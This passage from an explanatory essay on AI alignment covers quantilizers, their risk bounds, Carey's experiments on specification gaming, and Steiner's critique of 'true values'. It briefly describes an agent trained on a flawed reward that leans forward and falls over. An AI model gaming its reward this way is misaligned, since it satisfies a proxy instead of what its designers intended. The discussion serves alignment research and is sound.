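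A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by the utility function, then picks at random from the top fraction q. For example, with q = 1%, it picks from the best one per cent of what a person might do. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is at most

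D(a) / q.

So if people's actions cause, on average, an amount k of harm that the utility function misses, the quantilizer causes at most k / q. Suppose the scores of people's plans follow a bell curve, and one plan in a million is a disaster that scores very well. A maximiser might choose that plan every time.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above a typical plan | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
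|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the score by less than the last one did and multiplies the possible risk by ten. The bound is also much weaker for common faults, since one that appears in 1% of human plans could appear in every plan chosen at q = 1%. It also weakens quickly when a system quantilizes every step of a long plan separately. With q = 1%, three steps could make a particular sequence a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely, enough to make the one-in-a-million disaster certain.

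*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much good the utility function might be missing. Suppose people's actions often do slight hidden harm but occasionally do enormous hidden good, so that the average looks harmless. A quantilizer might drop the rare good actions and keep the harmful ones. If the hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

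Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than maximisers at all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car between two hills. The guarantee applied only in pinball. The results support quantilizing over maximising a flawed reward, but give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

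Some current methods for language models resemble quantilizers. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out that training on human feedback usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Another method is to generate several answers and use the best. Choosing the best of 100 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1%. But how to train a true quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

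The loss in performance is serious for ambitious value learning, which is meant to produce a system that does far better than people. A quantilizer based on human behaviour will almost never choose a plan that people would be very unlikely to think of, whether that plan would cause a catastrophe or cure cancer.

### Failure without true values

So far, failure has meant a low score on a person's true utility function. In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner objects that people have no such function. To infer someone's values, an observer has to decide which physical system counts as the person, how to interpret what it does, how to handle contradictions and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions lead to different values, and no fact about the brain shows which is right. If Steiner is right, an AI system can't fail by being too far from a person's true values, because no such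 values exist.

Steiner's alternative is to compare different reasonable models of a person with each other. In the example with music and friends, one model based on what the person does alone might give √x, and another based on what they say might give √x + √y. The models nearly agree about the first hour moved from friends to music and strongly disagree about the last. We can see this disagreement without knowing which model is right. *Goodhart*, the closing essay of the sequence, lists three ways a system can fail on this view:

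- It models people in a way they would object to.
- It settles disagreements between models in a way they would object to.
- It pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences.

The third explains why Steiner wants systems to be cautious about strange outcomes. Suppose nine models of someone's taste in food rate a meal 2 out of 10, and a tenth rates it 1,000. The average is about 102, so a system that averaged the models would choose this meal over one that all ten rate 8. Averaging them would be correct if they were equally likely guesses at a true value. Steiner thinks they are not guesses of that kind, so a system can reasonably give more weight to the pessimistic ones.

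One reader replied that Goodhart's law applies even if true values don't exist. On this view, the argument works like an impossibility proof, which is stronger the more it concedes. Maximising something close to people's values could end badly even if those values were perfectly definite, and the problem is at least as hard if people have no definite values. The warning therefore still holds, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is a good example of this form of argument. But the reply leaves open what designers should aim for instead, which was Steiner's main concern. Steiner answered that the big question is how to define misalignment formally without a unique standard.

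Steiner's criteria are circular, because a system needs a model of people to infer how they want it to model them. *Goodhart* accepts this circularity and leaves open how a system should compare preferences across models that describe the world differently. Comparing models also can't reveal a good that all of them leave out. One reader noted that every option may be unfamiliar when the future is unlike the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technology. A system allowed to act only where all its models agree might then be unable to act at all.
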